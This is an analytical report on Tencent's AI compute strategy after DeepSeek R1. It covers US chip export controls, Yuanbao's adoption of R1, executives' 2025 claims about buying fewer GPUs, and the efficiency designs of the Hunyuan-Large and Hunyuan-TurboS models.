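# Tencent's compute-efficiency strategy for its Hunyuan models after DeepSeek

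## Tencent's chips, its Hunyuan models and its adoption of DeepSeek R1

Tencent, an internet company in Shenzhen, makes its money from games, advertising, payments and cloud computing. In March 2025 it was China's most valuable company, according to Fortune's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025). Most people in China know it through Weixin, the mainland version of the messaging and payment app WeChat, which has more than a billion monthly users. Tencent also develops a family of AI language models called Hunyuan, which it now markets as Hy. It has run a chatbot app, Yuanbao, since May 2024.

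In February 2025 Tencent added R1, a model from the competing Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek, to both apps. During that year, Tencent's executives told investors that better software and leaner model designs would let the company buy fewer new AI chips than once expected. US export controls were also limiting which chips Tencent could buy, so it is hard to tell whether the company was economizing by choice or out of necessity, and the order of events matters.

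The chips are GPUs, which companies use to train and run most large AI models. Chinese companies most want the ones made by the American firm Nvidia. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, using large amounts of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and every token takes some computation. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the product, and requires more computation as usage grows.

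Tencent and DeepSeek both build their large models as mixtures of experts. Science and Technology Daily's *国产大模型改写全球AI调用版图* (2026) compares the design to a firm with dozens of specialists that calls in only the few best suited to a job. The specialists are sub-networks, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token, so most parameters are unused at any one step. Hy3 Preview, a Tencent model from April 2026, has 295 billion parameters and activates 21 billion, according to Caixin's *Tencent Unveils New AI Model to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026). Activating only about 7% of the parameters reduces the computation per token roughly in proportion, but the GPUs still have to hold all 295 billion in memory.

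R1 is also a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps with mathematics, code and other multi-step problems, but it uses more tokens. A company that replaces an ordinary chatbot model with a reasoning model should therefore expect a larger inference bill for the same number of questions.

### The chips Tencent held

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip that complied with the new limits, and Tencent was the first to order it. A year later, a second round of controls covered the H800 too. On an earnings call that November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough chips to develop Hunyuan for "at least a couple more generations", as Deng reported in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. Tencent also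 indicated that it would look for domestic alternatives.

Lau's assurance covered only the development of Hunyuan, which is mostly training, and a "generation" of models has no fixed size. A stockpile that is ample for training two more models could still be too small for answering questions from a billion Weixin users.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic than its best products but had a large, fast memory, making it better suited to inference than to training. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well. By then R1 had been running in Tencent's products for two months. Fortune reported that Tencent had also increased its purchases of AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, when it could still buy H20s freely. The licence rule therefore cannot be why Tencent turned to DeepSeek. Older controls had already cut Tencent off from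 Nvidia's strongest training chips, which might be part of the explanation, but no Tencent executive gave that as the reason.

### What DeepSeek showed in January 2025

DeepSeek, a small Chinese laboratory working under export controls, released R1 on 20 January 2025. On many mathematics and programming tests, R1 came close to the best reasoning model that OpenAI sold at the time. DeepSeek published R1's parameters for anyone to download for free.

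The most widely repeated figure was a training cost of about $5.6 million. It comes from the technical report on V3, the general model on which DeepSeek built R1, and represents 2.788 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or $5.576 million. That covers one training run. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs of designs, algorithms and data. The figure also omits salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. A team that already knew DeepSeek's method might repeat the run for roughly $5.6 million, but a team that had to develop the method itself would spend a good deal more.

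Even so, 2.8 million GPU hours was very little for a model of that quality, and many investors concluded that AI companies might not need ever more GPUs. Tencent's executives soon used this idea for their own purposes. But the training cost hardly mattered for Tencent's adoption of R1, because DeepSeek had already paid it and Tencent only had to run inference.

### R1 enters Yuanbao and Weixin

Yuanbao began offering R1 alongside Hunyuan on 13 February 2025, according to TechNode's *Tencent's AI assistant Yuanbao rises to second on Apple's free app chart* (2025). TechNode reported that users got the full-capacity version free of charge, meaning the whole 671-billion-parameter model rather than one of the small derivatives that many services ran to save money. Four days later, Tencent let selected users choose between R1 and its own reasoning model, Hunyuan T1, which it opened to everyone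 on 19 February. Tencent promised in a post quoted by Fortune that the writing would be "more 'human'" with two reasoning models on offer.

On Sunday 16 February, three days after adding R1 to Yuanbao, Tencent confirmed that it was testing the model in Weixin's search function, according to Caixin's *Tencent, Baidu Look to Capitalize on DeepSeek’s Stunning Rise* (2025). This was quick for an app that Tencent changes rarely and carefully. Users in the trial saw an "AI Search" button in the chat interface. TechNode reported that the answers drew on public Weixin accounts and other online content but excluded private chats and Moments posts. RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates* calls Tencent the first major Chinese technology company to integrate DeepSeek's technology. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not add R1 to its chatbot Doubao.

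Traffic then overloaded the search test, and Weixin began sending people who wanted R1 to download Yuanbao, Lu reported in *Riding the DeepSeek wave*. Tencent may have been short of GPUs, but the redirection doesn't prove it. Yuanbao also used R1 to answer questions, so moving a user from one app to the other saved no computation by itself. The search service may have been the weak point, or Tencent may have expected the download to put some users off. The redirection also brought Yuanbao new users from China's largest app, which Tencent probably welcomed. The evidence from February shows little more than what Lu reported, that the surge strained Tencent's infrastructure and raised its costs.

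On 22 February Yuanbao passed Doubao to take second place among free apps in Apple's China store, behind DeepSeek's app. Tencent released Windows and macOS versions on 1 March. On 3 March Yuanbao passed DeepSeek to take first place. Later that month Tencent's leadership told investors that the app's daily users had risen more than 20-fold during February and March, RTÉ reported.

Yuanbao's twenty-fold increase is less impressive because it started from a small base. DataEye, a firm that tracks digital marketing, estimated that the app had 1.18 million iPhone downloads in the third quarter of 2024, while Doubao had 71.68 million, about 60 times as many. Download rankings also measure new downloads, not how many people keep using the app.

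### DeepSeek's pull and Tencent's advertising

Tencent did not leave this growth to word of mouth. Before 15 February, by DataEye's count, Doubao and Kimi, the chatbot of the start-up Moonshot AI, had each been advertising two to three times as heavily as Yuanbao. Tencent raised its volume that day and again, steeply, on the 18th, and at the peak it had more than 11,000 different ads out in a single day. Between 18 and 23 February it released 55,000, up 345% from the previous six days, according to Lv, in *Tencent Boosts Paid Ads for AI Assistant App*. The six days before must therefore have seen around 12,000. (Lu gives the same percentage as a month-over-month rise, which is probably a slip in translation: the usual Chinese term compares any period with the one before it.)

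TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, gave a much larger figure for Tencent's spending on ads for the app, 2.81 billion yuan ($390 million) in 27 days. That may be ten times too high. Chinese writers give large sums in units of 100 million, so 281 million yuan becomes 2.81 units, which is easy to misread as 2.81 billion. DataEye's ad counts are the safer guide, although they don't show what Tencent paid.

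Tencent added R1 to Yuanbao on 13 February and sharply increased its advertising on the 15th. Because the two events were only two days apart, download charts can't separate their effects. They were also connected, since much of the advertising promoted DeepSeek. Tencent even bought the ad placements that Baidu, China's largest search engine, sells for the search term "deepseek". DataEye's researchers linked the intensity of the campaign to the integration of R1.

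Doubao and Kimi had both advertised more heavily at their peaks than Yuanbao did at its peak that February, as Lv notes, so heavy advertising was not new in this market. Yet Yuanbao passed them both in downloads within days of adding R1. A year later, Tencent spent a billion yuan on giveaways in Yuanbao over the Spring Festival, and usage then fell back roughly to its pre-holiday level, according to TMTPost's *字节算力承压、腾讯两头下注* (2026). With no novelty to support it, that spending raised usage only briefly. But people could already use R1 for free in DeepSeek's own app, so the model's appeal does not explain why they went to Yuanbao for it. DeepSeek probably created the demand, and Tencent's ads and Weixin's redirections probably steered a large part of it to Yuanbao, though how large a part is unknown.

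### Own models and other people's

Pony Ma, Tencent's founder and chief executive, told reporters in March 2025 that the company had "adopted a dual-core technical strategy," according to Fortune. He compared the arrangement with Tencent's games business, which publishes both its own studios' titles and titles licensed from others. Ma argued that the two kinds complement each other and give players the best experience. By this reasoning, Yuanbao users needn't care who trained the model, so Tencent can keep them even when its own models aren't the best. Tencent also used R1 in its games business, as the basis of an assistant that coaches players in the shooter Peacekeeper Elite.

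Tencent's adoption of R1 resembles its publishing of licensed games in that both rely on its distribution, but the financial terms are less alike. A publisher of licensed games shares its revenue with the studio. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to run, change and sell the software without paying its maker, so it earned no licence fee from R1's success in Yuanbao. Somebody also had to supply computation for every question users put to R1 in Yuanbao, which is not usually the case with a licensed game.

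Tencent also adopted R1 to give itself time to improve Hunyuan, according to Lu. It had been the last of China's big internet companies to launch its own large language model and an accompanying consumer app. A Tencent insider told Jiemian that the company had long worked on large language models defensively, because it doubted they would make money. With R1, Yuanbao could offer a first-rate model without waiting for Hunyuan to catch up.

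This motive fits the timing better than Ma's does. If using outside models had been a long-held principle, Yuanbao could have offered one before February 2025. Both accounts could still be true, and Tencent did not use R1 as a reason to train less. In the same results call, Lau said the company would increase its investment in Hunyuan. The dual-core policy made having the best model in-house somewhat less urgent, but Tencent still needed GPUs, and the policy probably increased that need by bringing many users of a reasoning model to Yuanbao.

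Weixin and Yuanbao brought DeepSeek's model to people who might never have installed its app. DeepSeek's app temporarily lost first place on the download chart to Yuanbao, which was offering DeepSeek's own model, but the longer-term damage looks small. The app had 127 million monthly users in May 2026, down 24%, according to QuestMobile figures reported by TMTPost. TMTPost said that most of those who left had come out of curiosity during the R1 craze, and that those who stayed were opening the app more often. The departing users had not all gone to Yuanbao, which ranked below DeepSeek in the same table. In any case, DeepSeek's main business is with developers and companies that pay to call its models.

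Tencent eventually invested in DeepSeek. DeepSeek had been funded entirely by High-Flyer, the hedge fund that its founder Liang Wenfeng also started, until it raised about 50 billion yuan in June 2026. Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026) reported that Tencent was still considering a contribution of roughly 10 billion yuan; a day later, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) listed that sum as invested. That would make Tencent the largest backer after Liang himself, who put in 20 billion. The investment gave Tencent little control, because all investors except a state fund had to go through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. In October, Tencent was reportedly among the largest prospective investors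 in a further round of up to 100 billion yuan, intended mainly for computing power, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

### DeepSeek models at Tencent in late 2026

Yuanbao has moved back towards Tencent's own models. Caixin reported that, with the launch of Hy3 Preview in April 2026, Tencent set out to replace DeepSeek as the app's primary model. This implies that a DeepSeek model had handled most of Yuanbao's requests until then, more than a year after DeepSeek was introduced as one of two options. Tencent released the finished Hy3 in July and listed Yuanbao among the products already using it. On 4 November, Tencent (2026) released Hy3's successor, Hy4.

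DeepSeek may still be available in Tencent's Yuanbao app. When Tencent began a limited trial of Hy4 there in August, the model menu still included DeepSeek's reasoning model beside Hy3, according to Daily News' *Tencent Begins Gray Testing Flagship AI Model Hunyuan Hy4 in Yuanbao App*. That article is an automated news summary, so it is weak evidence, and the menu may have changed since Hy4's release.

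It is even less clear whether Weixin's search still uses DeepSeek. In June 2026 Tencent opened an AI interface to all developers of mini-programs, the small apps that run inside Weixin, but TMTPost's report does not name the model behind it.

Tencent's cloud business is the clearest example, at least up to the summer. In June 2026, Tencent Cloud's developer guide, *DeepSeek 调用指南*, listed five DeepSeek models. Tencent released the final version of one of them, V4 Flash, on 31 July, at the same time as DeepSeek, according to an August notice from Tencent Cloud (2026). Some of the five are "vendor direct" models, for which DeepSeek provides the service and Tencent passes on requests without guaranteeing that the service will work. DeepSeek presumably has to supply the GPUs for those models.

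## Tencent's case in 2025 for buying fewer new GPUs

Tencent's executives made their case on quarterly earnings calls on 19 March, 14 May and 13 August 2025. Lau and James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, made the efficiency claims. Pony Ma talked about the dual-core strategy in March and about increasing AI investment in May, but left the discussion of chips to his colleagues.

### The March claim and the March budget

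Mitchell said in March that, for a time in 2024, people believed each new generation of language models would need about ten times as many GPUs as the last. He said DeepSeek's breakthroughs had ended that period, and that Tencent and others were now getting much more training out of the GPUs they had, "without needing to add additional GPUs at the pace previously expected" (Data Center Dynamics, 2025). He also said Chinese companies spent less than American ones because they generally put efficient use of their GPU servers first, and that this did not necessarily make their technology worse.

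Data Center Dynamics reported that Tencent was slowing its deployment of GPUs, while Fortune ran a headline on the day of the call about Tencent speeding up its AI spending. Tencent's budget is consistent with Fortune's headline. Capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, more than tripled in 2024, from 23.9 billion yuan to 76.8 billion (about $10.7 billion), according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025). That was just under 12% of revenue, and Tencent told investors to expect a share in the low teens for 2025. If revenue grew by another 8%, as it had in 2024, a 13% share would come to about 93 billion yuan, a fifth more than the year before. Tencent was therefore planning slower growth from a much higher base. Mitchell was comparing purchases with an earlier forecast, and a company can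 buy fewer chips than it forecast while still buying more than it did the year before.

The word "slowdown" still has some basis. Tencent spent 36.6 billion yuan in the last three months of 2024, nearly half the year's total. Four quarters at that rate would have come to 146 billion, far above the guidance. Tencent may have been stocking up while it could, or several large deliveries may have fallen in the same quarter. The totals also include land, buildings and some intangible assets, so they can't be converted directly into a number of GPUs.

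Tencent could have afforded more GPUs. It announced the same day that it would buy back at least HK$80 billion of its own shares, nearly as much as its entire capital expenditure in 2024. Choice and chip supply are therefore likelier reasons for its restraint than a lack of money.

Mitchell's claim was also narrower than the coverage suggested, because it concerned training. The possible saving would come from applying methods like DeepSeek's to Hunyuan, not from running R1 in Yuanbao. His remark about Chinese companies in general is also hard to reconcile with Alibaba's promise, made shortly before, to spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is almost $18 billion a year, well above Tencent's 2024 total. Even where the remark holds, the companies may not have been thrifty by choice, since a firm that can't buy the best chips has to make good use of the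 ones it has.

### Lau's argument in May

By the May call, the H20 required a US export licence, and a UBS analyst asked how that would affect Tencent's spending and AI products. Lau's reply, transcribed in Alpha Spread's *Q1-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), is the fullest version of the company's case.

Lau began with the chips Tencent had already stockpiled, which would go first to uses with an immediate return, namely advertising and content recommendation. Mitchell said on the same call that banner ads have historically drawn clicks about 0.1% of the time and ads in a feed about 1%, while AI was pushing the rate on some of Tencent's placements towards 3%. Advertising brought in 32 billion yuan that quarter, so even a small improvement pays for a lot of hardware. Chatbot questions, by contrast, earn nothing directly. Lau pointed out that Chinese companies were giving their AI away, and he did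 not expect subscriptions to become the main business model.

Training came second. It needs higher-end chips, but Lau said that smaller clusters (groups of linked GPUs that work on one job) were now giving very good results. He saw a lot of potential in post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a large mass of text, and said this did not necessarily need very large clusters. He concluded that Tencent had enough high-end chips for a few more generations of models. That estimate was no shorter than the one he had given eighteen months earlier, in November 2023. Smaller training runs would explain this, and so would the vagueness of the word "generation".

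Sun (2025), in *Tencent Touts Enough GPU Stockpile for AI Model Training*, reported that Tencent was playing down the US controls. The title is accurate, but the assurance was again only about training, and Lau told the analysts that the larger need for GPUs was in inference. He proposed to meet it in several ways:

- **Better software.** Engineers can get more tokens per second from the same chip, for instance by processing many users' requests together or storing the model's parameters less precisely.
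- **Smaller models.** Many applications don't need the largest model, and Tencent could build or distil smaller ones for them. In distillation, a large model produces answers and engineers train a small model to imitate them. The small model is much cheaper to run and can come close to the large one on the tasks it has practised, though it usually does worse elsewhere. DeepSeek made its small versions of R1 this way.
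- **Other chips.** Tencent could use chips that were available in China or that it could still legally import. For smaller models it could also use ASICs, which are chips designed for a narrow kind of work.

Lau concluded that Tencent should probably spend more time on software and less on buying GPUs. This is a strong commercial argument because software improvements apply to every suitable chip the company already owns and need no export licence. A GPU bought for a free chatbot adds years of depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. Mitchell said depreciation was by far the most important cost that would narrow the gap between profit growth and revenue growth.

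Lau said that renting GPUs to cloud customers was a lower priority, particularly while GPUs were in short supply, but he did not say what priority Yuanbao's and Weixin's own inference had. Mitchell reported that limited GPU availability was constraining the cloud division's AI revenue. Part of what Lau presented as careful allocation was therefore rationing that left outside customers short of GPUs.

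### The "scaling law"

Lau said the clusters were smaller because Tencent had started, over the previous few months, to move away from a belief that American companies call the scaling law. He described it as requiring them to keep expanding the training cluster.

The term "scaling law" normally refers to a more modest finding, that the error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as researchers add parameters, data and computation, but each further improvement requires more of them than the last. In the version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the error is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation spent on training, so ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11%. The formula describes how much improvement a company gets from more computation, but whether that improvement is worth the money is a business decision, and competition may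 well force the company to buy it.

Good results on a smaller cluster are compatible with the scaling law. Half as many GPUs running for twice as long can do the same computation. A better model design or cleaner data can also lower the whole curve of loss against computation, so that a company gets a better model from the same computation, which is broadly what DeepSeek did with V3. The curve still slopes downwards, so a rival using the same method with ten times the computation should still get a better model. Lau didn't offer a case in which extra computation stopped helping while the method stayed the same, which he would have needed to contradict the law.

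He had better grounds for rejecting the budgeting rule that Mitchell described in March, of ten times the GPUs for each generation. Tencent could plausibly keep training good models with the chips it held. But having enough chips for training doesn't mean those models would keep up with the models of companies that combined efficient methods with far larger clusters.

It isn't clear whose results Lau was describing, either. Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025) reported that Tencent itself had trained its models on a smaller cluster over several months and achieved very good results. In the transcript, Lau says only that "we can see" such results are possible, which could also refer to DeepSeek. Caixin Global added that the smaller cluster freed computing resources for future versions of Tencent's models, which would mean that Tencent planned to use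 at least some of the saving for more training.

His point about post-training is sound up to a limit. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many trial answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Writing the answers is inference work, so a company can spread it over separate groups of chips, including weaker ones. Post-training can therefore do without one enormous cluster, but it still uses a great deal of computation when a reasoning model writes thousands of long trial answers.

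### Efficiency against demand

Lau said that if software made Tencent's inference twice as efficient, its GPUs would in effect double in capacity. That is true for a fixed workload, provided the answers don't get worse or slower. The number of GPUs a company needs is the number of tokens its users demand in a given time divided by the number each GPU can produce in that time, so doubling each GPU's output halves the number of GPUs needed.

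However, the workload was not fixed. If demand for tokens grows fivefold while efficiency doubles, Tencent needs 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 times as many GPUs. If demand grows at a steady percentage rate over a year, the doubling in efficiency covers only about the first five months of growth. Fivefold growth is an illustration, but it would only require users to ask two and a half times as many questions and receive answers twice as long.

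Lau himself conceded that reasoning models need many more tokens to answer a complicated question, and that agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with the help of other software, need more still. Tencent was already introducing reasoning models in Weixin, and Lau saw an opportunity to build an agent there too.

His other measures would reduce the need for GPUs further, because the savings multiply. If Tencent also moved half of its tokens to a small model that costs a tenth as much to run, the average cost per token would fall to 0.55 of what it was. Combined with the doubling from software, the overall gain would be about 3.6-fold. Fivefold demand would then require about 1.4 times as many GPUs, rather than five times as many, so Tencent would still have to buy more.

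In March, Tencent acknowledged that its GPU orders could rise with demand. In May, an analyst asked how the company would balance the pace of investment against revenue, and Lau answered that it wanted to go "full speed" in generating demand. He said that having more demand than the GPUs could handle would be a nice problem to have, but that Tencent wasn't there yet. This seems to conflict with Mitchell's account of cloud customers who already wanted more GPUs than Tencent could offer, so Lau was probably thinking of the company's own apps.

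### What changed by August

Lau repeated most of the argument in August, according to AllMind's *Q2 2025 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). He had no definite answer on whether Tencent could import American chips, because the American and Chinese governments were still talking. He said Tencent had enough chips for training and many options for inference, and was working on software to fit more onto each chip.

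By August, Tencent seemed to have put some of its May proposals into practice. When an analyst asked about the cost of free AI features, Lau said Tencent was using smaller models wherever it could, and that they cost much less than the flagship model. He also said Tencent was using different chips for inference, which the company had said in May it could "potentially" do.

Tencent's assurance about its chip supply for training weakened slightly between May and August, though the difference may only be in phrasing. In May, Tencent said its stock would last for a few more generations of models. In August, it said it had enough for training and for the "continuous upgrade" of existing models, but didn't say how long the supply would last. But training was also where Tencent had the fewest substitutes for Nvidia chips. Li (2025) cited a report in The Information that the company still relied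 heavily on them to train its models.

The scaling law did not come up again by name. Mitchell told investors that Tencent had introduced more effective "scaling" of both pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and post-training for Hunyuan. Tencent's *2025 Second Quarter Results Presentation* (2025) uses the same wording. This wording suggests that Tencent was still trying to improve its models by scaling up training, despite what Lau had said in May about moving on, though it doesn't show how many GPUs were involved.

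Tencent's clearest statement that restraint was a choice also came in August, after an analyst asked why it didn't put much more capital into Yuanbao and its newer AI app, ima. Lau replied that AI spending was already rising and would rise further, but that the company had to spend "smartly" and at the right tempo, rather than go all in on chips, staff and marketing at once. His examples were about marketing, though. He saw no reason to advertise ima heavily while Tencent was still working out what it was for, and the company had spent the second quarter trying to keep the users Yuanbao had gained in the first. These reasons explain a gradual product launch better than the number of GPUs Tencent bought.

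Mitchell said Tencent could earn more from advertising if the cost of GPUs suddenly became a burden. Ads made up a low-to-mid single-digit percentage of its short-video feed, compared with a low-to-mid-teens percentage at its competitors, and he saw no need yet to add more.

Lau said Tencent had not revised its spending target for the year. LongPort's *From increasing spending to WeChat Agent* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged Tencent had missed the target, mainly because of GPU supply. In both May and August he had cited better inference software, but he did not say how much efficiency Tencent had gained from it. The doubling in his May example was hypothetical.

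## How much computation Hunyuan-Large and Hunyuan-TurboS save

Tencent's engineers have published more exact figures than its executives gave investors. They described Hunyuan-Large in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, and Hunyuan-TurboS in May 2025. Tencent had launched TurboS at the end of February, about five weeks after R1, so its engineers must have settled the design, and probably done most of the training, before R1 came out. Tencent was therefore trying to save computation before DeepSeek popularized the idea.

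### Hunyuan-Large and its cache

Hunyuan-Large is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 52 billion of its 389 billion parameters for each token, according to the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024). One shared expert processes every token, and a router also sends each token to the best suited of 16 specialized experts. The team rated the model comparable to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. If that is right, Hunyuan-Large achieves similar quality with about an eighth of the computation per token.

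During training, each expert can process only a limited number of tokens at a time. When the router sends an expert too many, conventional systems drop the surplus. Tencent's "recycle routing" instead sends those tokens to randomly chosen experts that still have room. A random expert is unlikely to be the best one for a token, but the model still learns something from text that would otherwise be wasted.

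For inference, the more important saving is in memory. Most language models use attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, the model needs a key, which it uses to judge how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries the token's information. The GPU stores these in a key-value cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. The cache grows with every token of a conversation, and each user needs a separate one, so memory limits how many people a GPU can serve at once.

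Hunyuan-Large has 80 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism that look for different relationships in the text. In the original design each head stores its own key and value, and each number takes two bytes. If d is the count of numbers in a key, a token takes 2 × 2 × 80 × d = 320d bytes per layer. Tencent made two changes:

- The 80 heads share keys and values in 8 groups, which reduces the cache to 4 × 8 × d = 32d bytes.
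- Each pair of neighbouring layers shares one cache, which halves the average again, to 2 × 8 × d = 16d bytes.

The cache is 95% smaller, since 16 is 5% of 320. With 128 numbers per key, a common size, a conversation of 256,000 tokens would need about 34 gigabytes instead of about 670 across the model's 64 layers. Grouping the heads accounts for 90 of the 95 percentage points, and Meta's Llama 3 models already did that. Compared with a competitor that also grouped its heads, Tencent had halved the cache, which is still useful but would not let a GPU hold twenty times as many conversations as the competitor's.

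### Mamba layers in TurboS

TurboS is larger, with 560 billion parameters, of which 56 billion are activated. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes a model with 128 layers: 64 feed-forward layers (which contain the experts), 57 Mamba2 layers, and only 7 attention layers.

Attention becomes expensive in long texts because the thousandth token requires about a thousand comparisons and the ten-thousandth about ten thousand. The total for a text of n tokens is roughly n²/2, so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as many comparisons. A Mamba layer doesn't look back at the earlier tokens. It keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each token. In simplified form:

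h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + b(t) × x(t)

Here x(t) is the new token's input and h(t) is the state after the layer has read it. The layer calculates a and b from the new token, and they set how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the token to add. Each update takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, so a text ten times as long takes only ten times as much computation.

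A fixed-size summary has to lose detail, so TurboS keeps its seven attention layers to look up exact earlier passages. In those layers, computation still grows with the square of the text's length. They also need a cache. By the formula above, seven layers with eight groups take 4 × 8 × 7 = 224 units per token, against 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 for Hunyuan-Large. If the keys are the same size in both models, TurboS needs a cache about a fifth as large, plus a fixed amount of memory for the Mamba states.

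Storing those states in 16-bit numbers, the usual choice, could make the model repeat itself in long answers. Tencent's engineers switched to 32-bit numbers, which take more memory per state but cut the number of tokens the model wrote by 35% to 45% on competition-level mathematics and programming problems. On such problems, fixing the repetition probably saved more resources than the extra precision used.

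The engineers report that TurboS runs 1.8 times as fast as Hunyuan-Turbo, an earlier Tencent mixture-of-experts model without Mamba layers. This is close to the doubling that Lau used as an example in May 2025. If the speedup holds for a fully loaded server, Tencent could produce the same number of tokens with 44% fewer GPUs. But the speedup comes from both the new design and rewritten inference software, and the engineers don't say how much each contributed. They also don't give Hunyuan-Turbo's size, so part of the speedup may come from a size difference.

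### Short and long reasoning

R1 tends to reason at length even on easy questions. Tencent trained TurboS on examples from a separate "teacher" model so that it would reason at length only when a problem seems to need it.

To build the teacher, the engineers first trained a model that gives short answers and ran it on a large set of problems in mathematics, science and other reasoning subjects. They kept its correct answers as training examples. When an answer was wrong, they gave the question and the failed attempt to Hunyuan T1, Tencent's reasoning model, which continued until it reached the right answer. They then used the failed attempts and the correct answer together as one training example. The teacher was therefore trained on short solutions to easy problems and on long solutions that included corrections for hard problems.

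The engineers then refined this behaviour with reinforcement learning, rewarding long reasoning on difficult problems and short reasoning on simple ones. When several attempts were equally correct, the shorter ones received higher rewards. The engineers trained TurboS on the teacher's answers, so users don't have to switch reasoning on or off themselves.

### Computation per answer

Tencent tested the result on 6,000 prompts, 30% on science, technology, engineering and mathematics and the rest on general subjects. It ran each prompt five times and averaged the length of the answers. TurboS generated about 53% as many tokens as R1 and 40.5% as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The engineers describe the second figure as a share of Qwen3's "generation cost", but it reflects only the number of tokens. Each TurboS token takes more computation than a Qwen3 token because TurboS activates more parameters.

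Multiplying tokens by activated parameters gives a fairer but still rough comparison. The last column of the table is calculated from Tencent's figures and does not appear in its paper.

| Model | Average output (tokens) | Activated parameters (billions) | Computation per answer, TurboS = 100 (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 1,208 | 56 | 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2,284 | 37 | 125 |
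| Qwen3-235B | 2,979 | 22 | 97 |

On this measure, TurboS uses about 80% of R1's computation per answer, so the saving falls from nearly half to a fifth. It uses about 3% more than Qwen3, so it no longer saves any computation against that model.

The measure leaves out attention, which probably puts TurboS at a disadvantage, since its Mamba layers save the most computation on long texts. It also leaves out hardware effects, some of which favour Qwen3, which fits on fewer GPUs because it has 235 billion total parameters, compared with TurboS's 560 billion. TurboS saves tokens by recognizing easy questions, so its advantage over R1 would probably be smaller for a service whose users mostly ask hard ones.

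The comparison with R1 is only useful if the two models' answers are about equally good. In May 2025 they were nearly tied on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, with 1,356 points for TurboS and 1,355 for R1. Those rankings are now out of date, but they support Tencent's claim that TurboS matched R1 with fewer tokens.

R1 was no longer DeepSeek's only strong model. An updated V3 from March 2025, which does not write a separate chain of reasoning, scored 1,369 in the same ranking. It also averaged 80.2% on Tencent's own set of 23 benchmarks, against 77.9% for TurboS. It activates 37 billion parameters, so it would need less computation than TurboS if its answers averaged fewer than about 1,830 tokens, but Tencent did not include it in the token test. For many Yuanbao users, the updated V3 may have needed no more computation than TurboS, and DeepSeek offered it for free.

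### Computation in training

Lau argued in 2025 for using smaller models where possible, but TurboS had 44% more total parameters than Hunyuan-Large and 8% more activated parameters. Tencent also trained it on 16 trillion tokens, compared with 7 trillion for Hunyuan-Large.

The standard estimate of training computation is 6 × activated parameters × training tokens. That gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations for Hunyuan-Large and 5.4 × 10²⁴ for TurboS, which is 2.5 times as many. The *Hunyuan-Large* paper uses a multiplier of about 9.6 instead of 6 for mixture-of-experts models that handle long texts. Even with 9.6 for Hunyuan-Large and 6 for TurboS, a comparison that favors TurboS, the estimate for TurboS is still 1.5 times as high.

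DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion activated parameters, so TurboS also took about 1.6 times V3's computation. If Tencent used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did, the run would have needed about 4.6 million H800 hours, or 38 days on a cluster of 5,000 H800s. This estimate excludes experiments and post-training. The run would still be modest for a company of Tencent's size, which supports the executives' claim that Tencent had enough chips to train a few more generations of models. It doesn't show that each generation needed less computation than the last.

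According to the papers, Tencent's engineers used scaling laws to decide how to spend a given compute budget, which complicates Lau's remark that the company was moving away from the scaling law. To choose the size of Hunyuan-Large, they trained a series of small models, with between 10 million and 1 billion activated parameters, and extrapolated from the results. The extrapolation gave an optimum of about 58 billion activated parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens for their budget. They chose 52 billion and 7 trillion because quality changes little near the optimum. They write that they also designed TurboS "in compliance with scaling laws".

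### Tencent's work on DeepEP

Tencent also made DeepSeek's open-source library DeepEP faster. A large mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many GPUs, and DeepEP sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts chosen for it, then collects the results. In its notes on the library, DeepSeek credits Tencent's Network Platform Department with improving performance by up to 30% in April 2025.

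The 30% applies only to communication between GPUs. If communication took a quarter of the running time, making it 30% faster would shorten the total by about 6%, or less if the GPUs were already computing while they waited for data. *Hunyuan-TurboS* describes similar work, done with Tencent's network engineers, on sending and collecting tokens, so the 1.8-fold speed-up may already include some of this gain.

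### From Hunyuan-A13B to Hy4 flash

Tencent released smaller models later in 2025. Hunyuan-A13B, released in June, activates 13 billion parameters, and in August Tencent added four models, each with between 0.5 and 7 billion total parameters. Its larger models also became leaner, though this trend ended with Hy4.

| Model | Released | Total parameters (billions) | Activated (billions) | Share activated |
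|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 389 | 52 | 13% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | February 2025 | 560 | 56 | 10% |
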